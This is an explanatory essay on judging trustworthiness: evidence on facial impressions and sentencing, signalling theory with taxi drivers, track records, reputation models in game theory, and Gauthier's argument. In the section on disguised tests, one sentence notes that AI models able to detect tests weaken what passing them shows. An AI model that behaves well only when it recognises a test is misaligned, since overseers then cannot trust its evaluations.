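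Ten British students rated photographs of celebrities who were unknown in Britain. Any two students' trustworthiness ratings had a correlation of about 0.46, meaning they shared about 21% of their variation. Two students would agree about 65% of the time on which of two randomly chosen faces looked more trustworthy. The students also rated the faces a second time. Of the variation in each student's ratings that stayed the same both times, 59% was shared with the other students and 41% was personal.

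Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021), in *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, analysed about 2.6 million ratings of 120 faces by 11,481 people in 45 countries. Each person rated one of 13 traits, including trustworthiness. Averaged across the traits, differences between the faces accounted for only about 10% of the variation in ratings. About 29% came from some people giving higher ratings overall, and about 16% from individual tastes in faces. Agreement was lower than among the British students, probably because all these faces had neutral expressions, whereas some of the celebrities were smiling. The rater's country and region accounted for only about 3%. This is hard to reconcile with Cook and colleagues' view that people learn such impressions from their culture, unless they learn them mostly from films and stories that cross borders.

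What looks trustworthy also depends on the task. Chicago Booth's *Do You Look Trustworthy?* describes experiments in which Daniel Albohn, Stefan Uddenberg and Alexander Todorov used machine learning to generate a picture of each participant's idea of a trustworthy person. One participant's was a smiling, middle-aged white woman with big eyes, and another's was an older, rather stoic Asian woman. But when asked whom they would trust to fix a car or look after a child, people tended to agree on what a good mechanic or babysitter looked like, and the mechanic looked quite different from the babysitter.

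### The dispute over accuracy

The best-known evidence that people can detect trustworthiness from faces comes from *The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection* (Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz, 2012). Participants saw photographs of trustees who had either returned money or kept it, and were more likely to send money to those who had returned it. More intelligent participants did no better, and the judgement seemed to take no effort. Participants were less accurate when the photographs showed hair and clothing, apparently because they then relied more on conscious judgement, yet most people preferred these photographs. From this and similar work, several researchers concluded that people are right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

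In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) doubted that they can. Many of the earlier studies had reused the same photographs, and some had deliberately picked the ones that previous participants had judged most accurately. The conditions under which people judged accurately also differed between studies. One team found that people could judge men but not women, from pictures that included hair. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people judged women more accurately, and only when the hair was cropped out.

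Jaeger and colleagues photographed a new set of 31 trustees in Zurich. In their version of the trust game, the trustor could send 10 francs or nothing, and the trustee decided how much of the tripled sum to return. These trustees returned an average of 6.78 francs, so trusting them lost money on average.

In the first study, 131 other students played as trustors and saw a photograph of each trustee. The test of accuracy used only the 56 who saw unaltered photographs. They sent money more often to people they thought looked trustworthy, but not more often to people who returned more. Over 31 rounds, their choices were worth an average of 257 francs, compared with 260 for choosing at random and 310 for never sending anything.

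People might send money out of politeness, even to someone they expect to keep it. So in the second study, 266 students simply guessed how much each trustee had returned, and earned more for better guesses. Some saw only the face, while others also saw the hair. Neither group's guesses were detectably related to the amounts the trustees had returned.

When an ordinary statistical test finds no relationship, one may still exist, so Jaeger and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. In the first study, "no relationship" fitted about 35 times better than "some relationship". In the second, it fitted 64 times better for cropped photographs and 41 times better for uncropped ones. The only sign of accuracy came in the first study, where direct ratings of trustworthiness rose very slightly with the amount trustees returned. This pattern didn't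 recur in the second study.

That is strong evidence about these 31 faces but weaker evidence about faces in general. A correlation measured in 31 people has a standard error of about 0.18, so if the true correlation between looks and conduct were 0.14, many samples of this size would show no correlation.

Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) pooled earlier research in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* and found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people look and how trustworthy they are. Their second meta-analysis, which tested whether individual perceivers do better than chance, found a correlation of 0.27, with larger effects for judging aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than honesty, criminality or whether someone returns money.

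A correlation of 0.14 means that how trustworthy people look accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how trustworthy they are. If both follow bell curves, the more trustworthy-looking of two random people will be the more trustworthy one between 54% and 55% of the time, close to the figure the optimists reported. Noise in the measures of conduct may lower the correlation, but not by much. Even if those measures were as noisy as a single round of an economic game, removing the noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.16.

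Foo and colleagues conclude that accuracy this modest is unlikely to be of practical use. The Zurich game illustrates why. The trustees' returns had a standard deviation of 6.87 francs. Suppose that looks and returns correlated at 0.14 and a trustor met someone who looked two standard deviations more trustworthy than average (roughly the top 2%). She should expect him to return 6.78 + 2 × 0.14 × 6.87, or about 8.70 francs, which is less than the 10 she could keep.

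Astrid Hopfensitz, one of the original optimists, has since co-written a study that found no accuracy, *Detecting trustworthiness in strangers*, with Zylbersztejn, Babutsidze and colleagues (2025; published in a journal in July 2026). SKEMA Business School's *Can we tell whether a stranger is trustworthy* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 357 participants in Paris, Lyon and Nice predicted from neutral portraits how people had behaved in a game played for real money. They were right about 50% of the time. Some portraits drew more correct predictions than others, but this could happen even if looks were unrelated to conduct. If most people think a man looks honest, most of them will be right about him if he happens to be honest and wrong if he doesn't.

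The evidence is therefore consistent with very slight accuracy, or none. Bonnefon, in *Trustworthiness perception at zero acquaintance*, warns against giving more weight to evidence of prejudice than to evidence of accuracy when both are scant, and asks that both meet the same standard of proof. That seems fair. Laboratory evidence that faces influence decisions meets the standard much better than evidence from the courts does.

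### What a trustworthy face is worth

Jaeger and colleagues showed the other 75 trustors in their first study photographs in which software had shifted the shape of each trustee's face 30% of the way towards a typical trustworthy-looking or untrustworthy-looking face. Both versions showed the same person, who returned the same amount, but the odds that a trustor sent money were 2.7 times as high for the trustworthy-looking version. For example, if trustors sent money to the untrustworthy-looking version 40% of the time, they would send it to the trustworthy-looking version 64% of the time.

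Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012), in *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, measured how much more people invest in partners with trustworthy-looking faces. They used computer-generated faces without hair, glasses or clothes, so that these couldn't influence the result, and made a trustworthy-looking and an untrustworthy-looking version of each face. Participants could send up to 100 virtual pounds in each round. They sent an average of 62 to the trustworthy-looking versions and 44 to the untrustworthy-looking ones, a difference of 42%. When participants could invest up to £5 of real money, the difference was 40%.

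The difference shrank to 6% when participants also saw how each partner had behaved in earlier games. Partners with a good record received an average of 67 virtual pounds and those with a bad record received 21, so the record mattered far more than the face. A trustworthy face still helped partners, whether their record was good or bad.

These experiments had few participants (15 in the first and 20 in the higher-stakes second), and the partners were imaginary, though participants thought they were real. The trustworthy-looking faces also seemed slightly happier, so participants may partly have been responding to a hint of a smile. But the result agrees with the one from Zurich, where the trustees were real. Sutherland and Young (2022) add that perceived facial trustworthiness can predict consumers' choices and online lending, despite its limited accuracy.

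### Faces and death sentences

In *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes*, Wilson and Rule (2015) had online participants rate how trustworthy 742 men convicted of murder in Florida looked in photographs. Half of the men were on death row and half were serving life sentences. The men rated less trustworthy were more likely to be on death row. Scientific American's *Convicts with Untrustworthy, Aggressive Faces more Likely to Get Death Penalty* reports that this was true of both black and white prisoners.

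Wilson and Rule tested whether murderers who look less trustworthy receive harsher sentences because they committed worse crimes. They examined prisoners who were later exonerated and found that those who looked less trustworthy had also received harsher sentences. Because these prisoners hadn't committed the crimes, their faces can't have revealed how wicked they had been. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Trustworthiness of an Inmate’s Face May Seal His Fate*, Wilson and Rule argue that the pattern therefore reflects a bias that can mislead people whether or not faces contain some truth. But they had photographs of only 37 exonerated prisoners, 20 of whom had received death sentences.

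In a follow-up, *Hypothetical Sentencing Decisions are Associated with Actual Capital Punishment Outcomes*, Wilson and Rule (2016) found the same relationship among convicted murderers in Arkansas. They also showed participants photographs of non-criminals described as murderers, and the participants used facial trustworthiness when choosing hypothetical sentences.

Kramer and Gardner (2019), in *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing*, tried three times to repeat the Florida result, first with the original photographs, then with several photographs of each man, and then with a larger set of men. They found little support for it each time. How trustworthy a man looked also depended on which photograph of him they used. They concluded that facial trustworthiness has no influence on sentences in serious criminal cases.

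Hong et al. (2023), in *Reducing Facial Stereotype Bias in Consequential Social Judgments*, did find the relationship, using 400 of the original photographs, all of white men. They suggest that Kramer and Gardner missed it because their set of faces was too small and too similar. Because Hong et al. reused Wilson and Rule's photographs, their result confirms that raters see a difference between those two groups of pictures, but it isn't independent evidence about other prisoners. The difference was small. When a participant rated a man one standard deviation less trustworthy, the odds that he was on death row were about 6% higher, enough to move a 50% chance to between 51% and 52%. Averaging many people's ratings would probably predict who was on death row somewhat better.

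Even a large and reliable correlation wouldn't show that jurors had judged the men by their faces. The photographs were taken after sentencing, and life on death row may change how a man looks. Jurors also watch a defendant in person over a long period. In *The relationship between facial attractiveness and perceived guilt across types of crime*, Kramer, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) warn that a single still picture may be too simple a substitute.

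The claim that untrustworthy-looking faces lead to death sentences is therefore plausible but unproven. Kramer and Gardner's conclusion is too strong as well, since failing to find a small effect in variable photographs doesn't show that there isn't one. A better test would use several pictures of each defendant taken before sentencing and account for the seriousness of the crime.

### Reducing the bias

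Hong et al. report that people keep relying on faces even after learning that appearance doesn't predict trustworthiness, and that nudging them to ignore appearance hasn't worked either. In experiments by Rezlescu and colleagues, seeing a partner's record removed most of a trustworthy face's advantage. Hong et al. are therefore too pessimistic when they cite this work to say that knowing someone's past behaviour doesn't reduce the use of faces.

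Hong et al. tried to weaken the association itself, using a task presented as a memory test. Participants studied 20 white men's faces, half trustworthy-looking and half untrustworthy-looking, each paired with a sentence about something the man had done. In 80% of cases, the sentence contradicted the stereotype. For example, a trustworthy-looking man might have taken a bribe to improve a student's grade, while an untrustworthy-looking one volunteered at a homeless shelter. Participants saw each pairing three times. A control group saw the same kinds of faces with names instead.

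Trained participants' trustworthiness ratings no longer predicted which Florida prisoners were on death row, whereas the control group's did. The training had no clear effect on ratings of attractiveness, so it hadn't simply made people stop looking at the faces. When other participants recommended sentences for the prisoners, the training weakened but didn't remove the link between their recommendations and the real sentences. In a third experiment, the training also affected automatic reactions, which Hong et al. measured by how fast people classified words such as "kind" and "cruel" after glimpsing a face.

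In the last experiment, 395 people decided ten fictional small-claims cases, each with photographs of the plaintiff and the defendant. In the control group, the odds of a guilty verdict were about a third lower when the defendant was the trustworthy-looking one. In the trained group, they were 12% lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The training took only 60 short trials, and Hong et al. don't know how long its effects last. They tested it only on white men's faces, with participants recruited online, and hadn't registered their plans in advance. Trained participants relied less on faces, but the results don't show that they reached better verdicts. They were no less confident than the others, and slightly more confident when they found the defendant guilty. The training also mostly pairs trustworthy-looking faces with bad behaviour, which teaches the opposite false association.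 This seems to have roughly cancelled the stereotype here, but longer training might teach people to distrust anyone who looks honest.

When a decision doesn't require seeing the person, leaving out the photograph is a simpler solution. People may not welcome this, though. Zylbersztejn and Hopfensitz's participants overvalued seeing a stranger's face, even though their predictions from faces were no better than guesses.

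## Signals, imitation and track records

People can't do much to change the shape of their faces, but they choose many of the other cues strangers judge them by, such as their clothes, their manner and what they say about themselves. William Thompson's genteel appearance helped him steal other people's watches. Dishonest people learn what honest people look like and copy it, so some of the gap between perceived and actual trustworthiness is deliberate.

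### Judging the person and judging the signs

Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta set out a theory of how people infer trustworthiness from signs in *Trust in Signs* (2001). Gambetta and Hamill (2005), in *Streetwise*, apply it to taxi drivers deciding which strangers to pick up. A driver wants to know whether a passenger has what Bacharach and Gambetta call trust-warranting properties, which here are whatever would lead the passenger to pay the fare and do no harm. Honesty is one, but a passenger may also be safe because he is too busy, too rich or too timid to rob anyone. The driver has to infer all of these from signs.

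He therefore has to decide whether the passenger is safe, and whether the signs of safety are genuine or put on by a robber. Cook, in *Trust in Society*, describes the second problem as the central one for Bacharach and Gambetta. It covers concealment as well as display, since a robber who rolls down his sleeves to hide a tattoo is also imitating a harmless passenger.

Gambetta and Hamill illustrate the driver's choice with made-up payoffs. He gets 3 for carrying a good passenger, −3 for carrying a bad one and 0 for driving past, so he should stop if the passenger is more likely to be good than bad. If the payoff for a bad passenger were −300 instead of −3, he would need to be more than 99% sure. A driver who could be killed therefore needs signs that robbers can't easily copy, while weak evidence may be enough for someone lending a pen.

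### When a signal is reliable

A signal separates trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones if the benefit of being trusted makes it worth sending for the trustworthy but not for the untrustworthy. For example, drinking from a cup is a good way to show that it isn't poisoned, because it does an honest host no harm but would kill a poisoner.

A signal can work without being expensive for everyone, and expense alone can make things worse. Suppose an honest builder makes $2,000 on a job, while a fraud who takes the deposit and disappears makes $5,000. If a smart van costs $1,000 per job, both will pay for one. If it costs $3,000, only the fraud will, because he gains more from being trusted.

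A bond works better. Suppose the builder leaves $6,000 with a third party, who will give it to the customer if the work isn't done. This costs an honest builder almost nothing, since he will get the money back, but a dishonest one would lose more than he could steal. If the customer's deposit rose to $10,000, the same bond would no longer deter him. A large enough bond gives the customer a reason to rely on the builder for this job only. It doesn't prove that he is honest, because a dishonest builder could post it and then do the work to get his money back.

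Jaeger and colleagues report that some researchers doubt, for similar reasons, that faces could reveal trustworthiness. If people trusted anyone with a certain kind of chin, selfish people with that chin could exploit them, and the chin would stop being a reliable sign. This may be why researchers have found little or no accuracy in judgements of trustworthiness from faces.

### Taxi drivers in Belfast and New York

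Gambetta and Hamill chose to study taxi drivers because misjudging a passenger can be fatal. In the 1990s, an American taxi driver was about 60 times as likely as the average worker to be murdered on the job. In Belfast, attackers had killed 17 drivers since 1972, most of them Catholics. The researchers interviewed 45 drivers in Belfast and 63 in New York, along with passengers and dispatchers, and rode in taxis. They expected drivers to ignore signs that are easy to fake, such as a smile or a necklace with a cross, and to look for signs that are harder to fake, such as a familiar face or a physical disability.

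According to Möllering's (2006) review of the book, the taxi drivers preferred older passengers to younger ones, women to men, white passengers to black ones, people who phoned for a taxi to people who hailed one, and passengers absorbed in their own affairs to inquisitive ones. Several reassuring signs together counted for much more than one. Drivers needed local knowledge to interpret some signs, such as sobriety, which was suspicious in Belfast on a Saturday night.

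A driver judging whether a passenger is safe can go wrong in three ways. He may look for a property that has nothing to do with safety, such as being a Scorpio. He may look for a relevant property but use a false sign of it. For example, many people in Northern Ireland wrongly believed that Catholics' eyes are closer together, which could mislead a Catholic driver who avoided Protestant passengers for fear of a sectarian attack. Or he may rely on a sign that harmless passengers do show but that a robber can copy.

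Harmless passengers who look untrustworthy to drivers have the opposite problem. The black academic Lawrence Otis Graham used to wave a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* to get New York taxis to stop. A robber could buy a newspaper too, so this shouldn't fully reassure a driver. But it might persuade him to pull over and talk, and the passenger could then offer better evidence. Honest people therefore sometimes use the same tricks as dishonest ones. Like D'Cruz's shopkeeper, drivers who never stop for a certain kind of passenger don't find out that they were wrong.

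The study is better evidence of how drivers think than of how accurately they judge passengers. Gambetta and Hamill acknowledge that interviews can't properly test their theory, and they didn't measure how many refused passengers were harmless. They also found few impostors to interview. In Belfast, they found ten people who had run off without paying and three robbers. Drivers often spoke of gut feelings, which the researchers interpret as quick reasoning about signs. But drivers may be as mistaken as lie-catchers about which cues they use.

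Möllering objects, on different grounds, that a theory of signals can't explain trust. Even a cluster of signs leaves some doubt, and drivers told the researchers that they try not to think about the remaining danger. He argues that trust begins at this point, where prediction ends. He may be right about trust, but the theory is mainly about a driver's judgement of how safe a passenger is, which comes before trust in his sense.

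Passengers also have to judge drivers, and regulators can help by making taxis hard to imitate. To pose as the driver of a yellow cab in New York, a criminal would have to steal one and hope nobody compared his face with the photograph inside. In Derry, where more than two-thirds of the 1,500 taxis were illegal, a trade association proposed a shared logo with numbers identifying the firm and the driver. Such markings show that someone is a real taxi driver, but he can still cheat his passengers.

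### How much a signal should change a trustor's mind

Suppose a trustor thinks there is a 60% chance that a stranger is trustworthy, and that 90% of trustworthy people show a certain sign. How much she learns from seeing it depends on how many untrustworthy people show it too. If 80% of them do, the chance that he is trustworthy becomes:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.54 / 0.86 ≈ 0.63

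If only 10% of them do, it becomes 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93.

| Untrustworthy people who show the sign | Belief if the stranger shows it | Belief if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.14 |

The sign is equally common among trustworthy people in both rows, so a trustor can't tell from this alone how well it indicates trustworthiness. For example, if she knows that honest people usually make eye contact, she still needs to know how many dishonest people do.

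Collecting more of the weaker signs helps less than she might expect. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so she would need about 19 of them to match a single sign that only 10% of untrustworthy people show. Even that figure assumes the signs are independent, but someone who has bought the suit has probably practised the handshake too. A cluster is more useful when each additional sign is hard to fake.

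Her starting belief matters too. If only 5% of the people she meets are trustworthy, even the stronger sign raises the chance that someone is trustworthy to just 32%, so drivers in dangerous areas need stronger signs of trustworthiness than drivers elsewhere.

The rate of imitation can also change in response to what trustors do. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models this as a game in which impostors respond to how carefully people check, and people check more carefully when there are more impostors. In a simplified version, suppose a check costs $1, always exposes an impostor and saves the trustor $100 when it does. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 1% of the people who show the sign are impostors. Above that rate, everyone checks and imitation stops being worthwhile, while below it nobody checks and imitation becomes worthwhile again, so the rate settles at about 1%.

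Doubling what an impostor can gain doesn't change that figure, though people will have to check more often to keep imitation unprofitable. The figure halves if the victim stands to lose twice as much. In the full model, too, the rate of imitation surprisingly depends on how much the targets care about catching impostors, not on how much the impostors want to succeed. With moderately accurate checks, imitation may be rare even when lives are at stake. But this requires trustors to know roughly how common impostors are, and they often don't.

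### Watched and unwatched records

Trustworthiness seems harder to fake with a track record than with a suit, because a person must keep a rule to get a real record of keeping it. But an opportunist, who keeps rules only when it benefits them, can keep them while others are watching.

Suppose a trustworthy person always keeps the rule, while an opportunist keeps it 98% of the time when watched and 50% of the time when not. An employer initially thinks a new cashier is equally likely to be either. After the cashier keeps the rule *n* times in a row, the chance that he is trustworthy is 1 / (1 + *q*ⁿ), where *q* is the opportunist's rate of keeping the rule.

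| Record | Chance that an opportunist would have it | Chance that the cashier is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 watched successes | 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 5 unwatched successes | 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 | 0.97 |

Five unwatched successes are stronger evidence than fifty watched ones, and about as strong as 172 watched ones. An employer should therefore look for evidence of what the cashier did when he thought nobody would find out, and consider how likely an opportunist would be to have the same impressive record.

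More watched days help in this example only because opportunists slip up on 2% of them. After 200 watched successes, the chance that the cashier is trustworthy would be 98%. If opportunists slipped up on only one watched day in a thousand, the chance would be 55%, and if they never slipped up, it would stay at 50% however long the record grew.

Failures are also more informative when nobody is watching. Suppose trustworthy people make an honest mistake 1% of the time. A failure is then twice as likely to come from an opportunist as from a trustworthy person if someone was watching, and 50 times as likely if nobody was.

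Evidence about unwatched conduct is hard to get because somebody has to observe it. One way to get it is to check afterwards on something the trustee didn't expect anyone to check. Another is to disguise the test as ordinary life. In Belfast, Gambetta and Hamill learned that government inspectors were posing as passengers to catch drivers who picked people up illegally.

Disguised tests stop working if the trustee recognises them. Suppose an opportunist recognises 80% of the tests and behaves in those as if he were being watched. He will pass about 88% of all the tests (0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 50%). A trustee who passes five tests is then only 65% likely to be trustworthy, compared with 97% if opportunists recognised none. AI models that detect tests create the same problem.

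In Gambetta and Székely's (2014) *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness*, participants first decided whether to share money with someone, not knowing that others would use this decision to judge whether to trust them. They then learned this and could choose to make a second such decision, in which case the trustors would see both. The people most likely to make a second decision had been moderately generous in the first, and many of them seem to have wanted to distinguish themselves from the misers. The first decision is better evidence of how generous people are when they aren't trying to impress anyone.

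A few observations of how someone acts when they don't expect to be checked are sometimes enough to judge whether they are trustworthy. Tang (2020), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision*, studied whether New York taxi drivers took unnecessarily long routes, which passengers often can't detect. Some drivers did this on almost every trip and others almost never did. If that is right, comparing one or two of a driver's ordinary trips with a map would usually show which kind he was.

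### Why opportunists protect their reputations

A good reputation is valuable because people act on it. In *Who Uses Reputation Information for Their Decision to Trust?*, Twardawski, Köhler and colleagues ran four studies with 1,171 participants in total, some about renting out a car and one using trust games for real money. A better reputation consistently increased trust. An opportunist may therefore behave well now so that people will trust him later.

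David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 how this could work even when everyone knows that the relationship will end. They modeled a chain store that wanted competitors to believe it would fight anyone who entered its market. For a simpler example of the same logic, suppose a borrower will ask for 100 loans, each from a different lender who can see his whole record. A lender makes $20 if he repays and loses $40 if he doesn't, so she needs at least a two-thirds chance of repayment to break even on average.

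If everyone knows that the borrower is an opportunist, nobody lends. He would keep the 100th and last loan because he has no later lender to impress, so the last lender refuses. He then has no reason to repay the 99th loan, so that lender refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier loan.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that he is an honest man who always repays. The last lender wants to be at least two-thirds sure that he is honest. The lender before her can accept worse odds, because an opportunist will sometimes repay her to get the last loan. He does so just often enough that a repayment raises the next lender's belief to two-thirds. If the earlier lender believes he is honest with probability *p*, her chance of being repaid is *p* ÷ ⅔, which reaches the two-thirds she needs when *p* is at least 4/9. Repeating the calculation gives a minimum belief of (⅔)ⁿ with *n*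 loans left. For six loans this is about 9%, so a 10% chance of honesty is enough for the first lender to lend.

As a result, an opportunist repays all of the first 94 loans and starts to default at random only in the last six. An honest borrower would also have repaid all 94, so the lenders can't learn from those repayments which kind he is. They should still think there is only a 10% chance that he is honest, even though they were right to lend to him.

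This requires some strong assumptions. Everyone must reason perfectly, know when the relationship will end and see every past repayment. The borrower must care about future loans as much as present ones and gain something from a loan even when he repays it. Lenders must also believe there is at least a small chance that he is honest, because otherwise he can't begin to build a reputation.

In an experiment by Goeschl and Jarke, trustors who had to pay to see whether their partner had been trustworthy trusted as much as others did but checked much less, and mostly in the early rounds. Early checks are useful because what a trustor learns can guide more of her later decisions. But an opportunist has the most to lose from being caught early on, so that is when he has the most reason to behave well. The trustor should therefore save some checks for when her partner is about to leave or is handling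 an unusually large sum.

### Why false reputations wear out

In the loan example, lenders see exactly what the borrower did, but often people see only a result that depends partly on luck. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proved that a false reputation can't last forever under these conditions.

Imagine a restaurant whose cook either always takes care or is an opportunist who would rather cut corners. A careful meal turns out badly 10% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time. If diners are 99.9% sure that the cook is always careful, one bad meal lowers their confidence only to about 99.7%. An opportunist with this reputation therefore loses almost nothing by cutting corners occasionally. But if he does so for one meal in ten, about 1,200 of 10,000 meals will be bad instead of 1,000, a difference of more than six times the standard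 deviation expected from chance. Diners who keep track will eventually realise what kind of cook he is.

He could avoid this by always taking care, but then the diners would learn nothing from how each meal turned out, and he would have no reason to take care. So he has to lapse sometimes, and the diners find him out through those lapses.

The theorem assumes that a long-lived player, such as the cook, faces a series of people who each deal with him once, and that his type never changes. Any result must be possible whatever he does, but people must be able to work out how he usually behaves if they see enough results. The conduct he is known for must also be something an opportunist wouldn't choose if he had no reputation to protect.

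This result depends on diners having an imperfect view of the kitchen and on the cook's type staying fixed. If diners could see everything, one lapse could ruin the cook's reputation, so he might never lapse and might keep his false reputation for ever. It would be false only about his disposition, since he would prepare every meal as carefully as an honest cook. If the restaurant might change hands at any time, diners could learn less about the current cook from the old record, and Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last because of continual uncertainty of this kind.

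"Eventually" can mean a very long time. The theorem does not specify when, and earlier work that Cripps and colleagues cite shows that a patient player can profit from a reputation for a long while first. The eventual outcome therefore does little to help diners who eat there in the meantime.

### When fear of a bad name makes good people act badly

Concern for reputation usually improves an opportunist's behaviour, but it can make an honest person behave worse. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which this concern destroys all the benefit of dealing with the honest person.

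Their example is a car mechanic. Half the cars he sees need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only he can tell which. There is a 90% chance that he is honest and wants to do the right repair, and a 10% chance that he is bad and always replaces the engine. Motorists see which repairs he has done but not whether they were necessary. Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to a motorist and the wrong one costs her $300. If honest mechanics always do the right repair, she should hire him as long as the chance that he is bad is below 50%.

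Each engine a mechanic replaces doubles the odds that he is bad. After three in a row, the chance is 47%, and after a fourth it would be 64%, so nobody would hire him again. If the fourth car really does need an engine, an honest mechanic who cares about future business will do a tune-up instead, which also proves that he isn't bad. But motorists can predict this, and one who will get a tune-up whatever is wrong with her car loses $100 on average, so she won't hire him after three engines. Replacing the third engine would therefore end his business, so he won't do that either, and the same reasoning then applies to the second and the first. In the end nobody hires him, although he is probably honest and wants to do the right repair.

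Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, trace this result to two features. Customers can stay away, and anything the mechanic does that would make them want to hire him could also look like the work of a bad mechanic. The paper also shows that reputation needn't be harmful if people think it likely enough that the mechanic is committed to the conduct he would most like to be known for.

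The example also depends on a patient mechanic and on motorists who each come only once. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when everyone has long-term aims. A company with a fleet of cars might risk an unnecessary engine or two to find out whether the mechanic is honest. One-time customers don't have that incentive, because others would benefit from what they learn. They would be better off if someone could check the old engines, since an honest mechanic could then replace one without looking like a cheat.

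## Why be trustworthy rather than only seem so

The prospect of future business gives an opportunist a reason to behave well only when somebody might find out. Glaucon asked about cases where nobody would, such as that of the shepherd whose ring made him invisible. If people benefit from being trusted, and others decide whom to trust by appearances, why keep a rule when nobody can see?

Some philosophers answer that being trustworthy benefits a person even when nobody would see a betrayal, because other people can partly tell what someone is like without seeing what he does. Others think people have reason to be trustworthy whether or not it benefits them.

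### Two farmers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help with his harvest. If the first farmer receives help today, he gains nothing by returning it tomorrow. His neighbour expects this and doesn't help him, so both lose their harvests.

The first farmer loses his corn because his neighbour knows he wouldn't return the favour. If he would return it and his neighbour could tell, he would get help today in exchange for a day's work tomorrow. He would do better still by only seeming trustworthy, since he would get the help without doing the work. So the case for actually being trustworthy depends on how well his neighbour can tell the difference.

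### Gauthier's condition

David Gauthier compared two dispositions in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). An opportunist, whom Gauthier calls a straightforward maximizer, always does what benefits him most. A conditional cooperator, or constrained maximizer, does her part in a mutually beneficial arrangement if she expects the other person to do the same, even when she could gain by cheating. With anyone else, she behaves like an opportunist.

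If people were transparent, conditional cooperators would work with one another and opportunists would be left out. Opportunists would do better if people were opaque, because they could cheat without losing any chances to cooperate. Gauthier thought real people are somewhere in between, or "translucent".

Suppose people meet in pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. Someone who cheats a cooperating partner gets 1, and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets *u″*, and if both cheat, each gets the smaller amount *u′*. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes an opportunist for a cooperator and loses out. The average payoffs are:

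Conditional cooperator: *r*[*pu″* + (1 − *p*)*u′*] + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*u′*

Opportunist: *r*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*u′*] + (1 − *r*)*u′*

Both would get at least *u′* if nobody ever cooperated, so it is easier to compare what they gain or lose relative to that. The conditional cooperator gains *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) from her own kind and loses (1 − *r*)*qu′* to opportunists. The opportunist gains *rq*(1 − *u′*) by cheating cooperators. Her disposition pays better than his if her net gain is larger, and dividing through by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

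*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*))

The first term on the right compares what an opportunist gains by cheating with what two cooperators gain by working together. The second term reflects the conditional cooperator's losses to opportunists and grows as opportunists become more common. If *u″* is 2/3 and *u′* is 1/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of conditional cooperators | Value that *p*/*q* must exceed |
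|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

Suppose half the population are conditional cooperators, who recognise each other 80% of the time. If opportunists fool them 20% of the time, the ratio of the two rates, *p*/*q*, is 4, and cooperators average 0.43 against the opportunists' 0.40. If opportunists fool them 30% of the time, the ratio falls to 2.7 and opportunists average slightly more than cooperators.

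### How much the condition proves

Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that leading game theorists have disputed whether the prisoner's dilemma, the general form of the farmers' problem, is a suitable tool for moral theory at all. One objection is that if payoffs simply record what a player would choose, a rational player can't choose the lower one. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, replies that payoffs can instead measure how much a person prefers each outcome when nobody else's choice is involved. Gauthier can then legitimately ask whether she should always pursue the higher payoff in a game.

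A more serious difficulty is that people may not be translucent enough. Sugden points out that Gauthier combines a theory about perfect reasoners with informal guesses about how well real people read each other. In research on lie detection, people believe true statements only about 1.15 times as often as lies. If strangers recognised dispositions no better than that, *p*/*q* would be too low for any row of the table.

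People who have worked together for years can presumably do better. The required ratio also falls when cooperation is worth much more than mutual cheating and nearly as much as successful cheating. With *u″* at 0.95, *u′* at 0.1 and 90% of people conditional cooperators, the ratio is only 1.07. So Gauthier's argument is fairly strong for business partners with a lot to gain from each other, but weak for a stranger tempted to keep a lost wallet.

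The argument also assumes that everyone else's disposition is fixed. If *p*/*q* is 4, becoming a conditional cooperator is advantageous only when more than a third of the population already are. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument therefore works only for one rational person joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition, nobody can treat *r* as fixed, and a society of opportunists can be as stable as a society of cooperators. Gauthier accepted part of this, writing that it wouldn't be advantageous to be a constrained maximizer "in a world of Fooles". "Foole" is Thomas Hobbes's name for someone who thinks it reasonable to break agreements when doing so is to their advantage.

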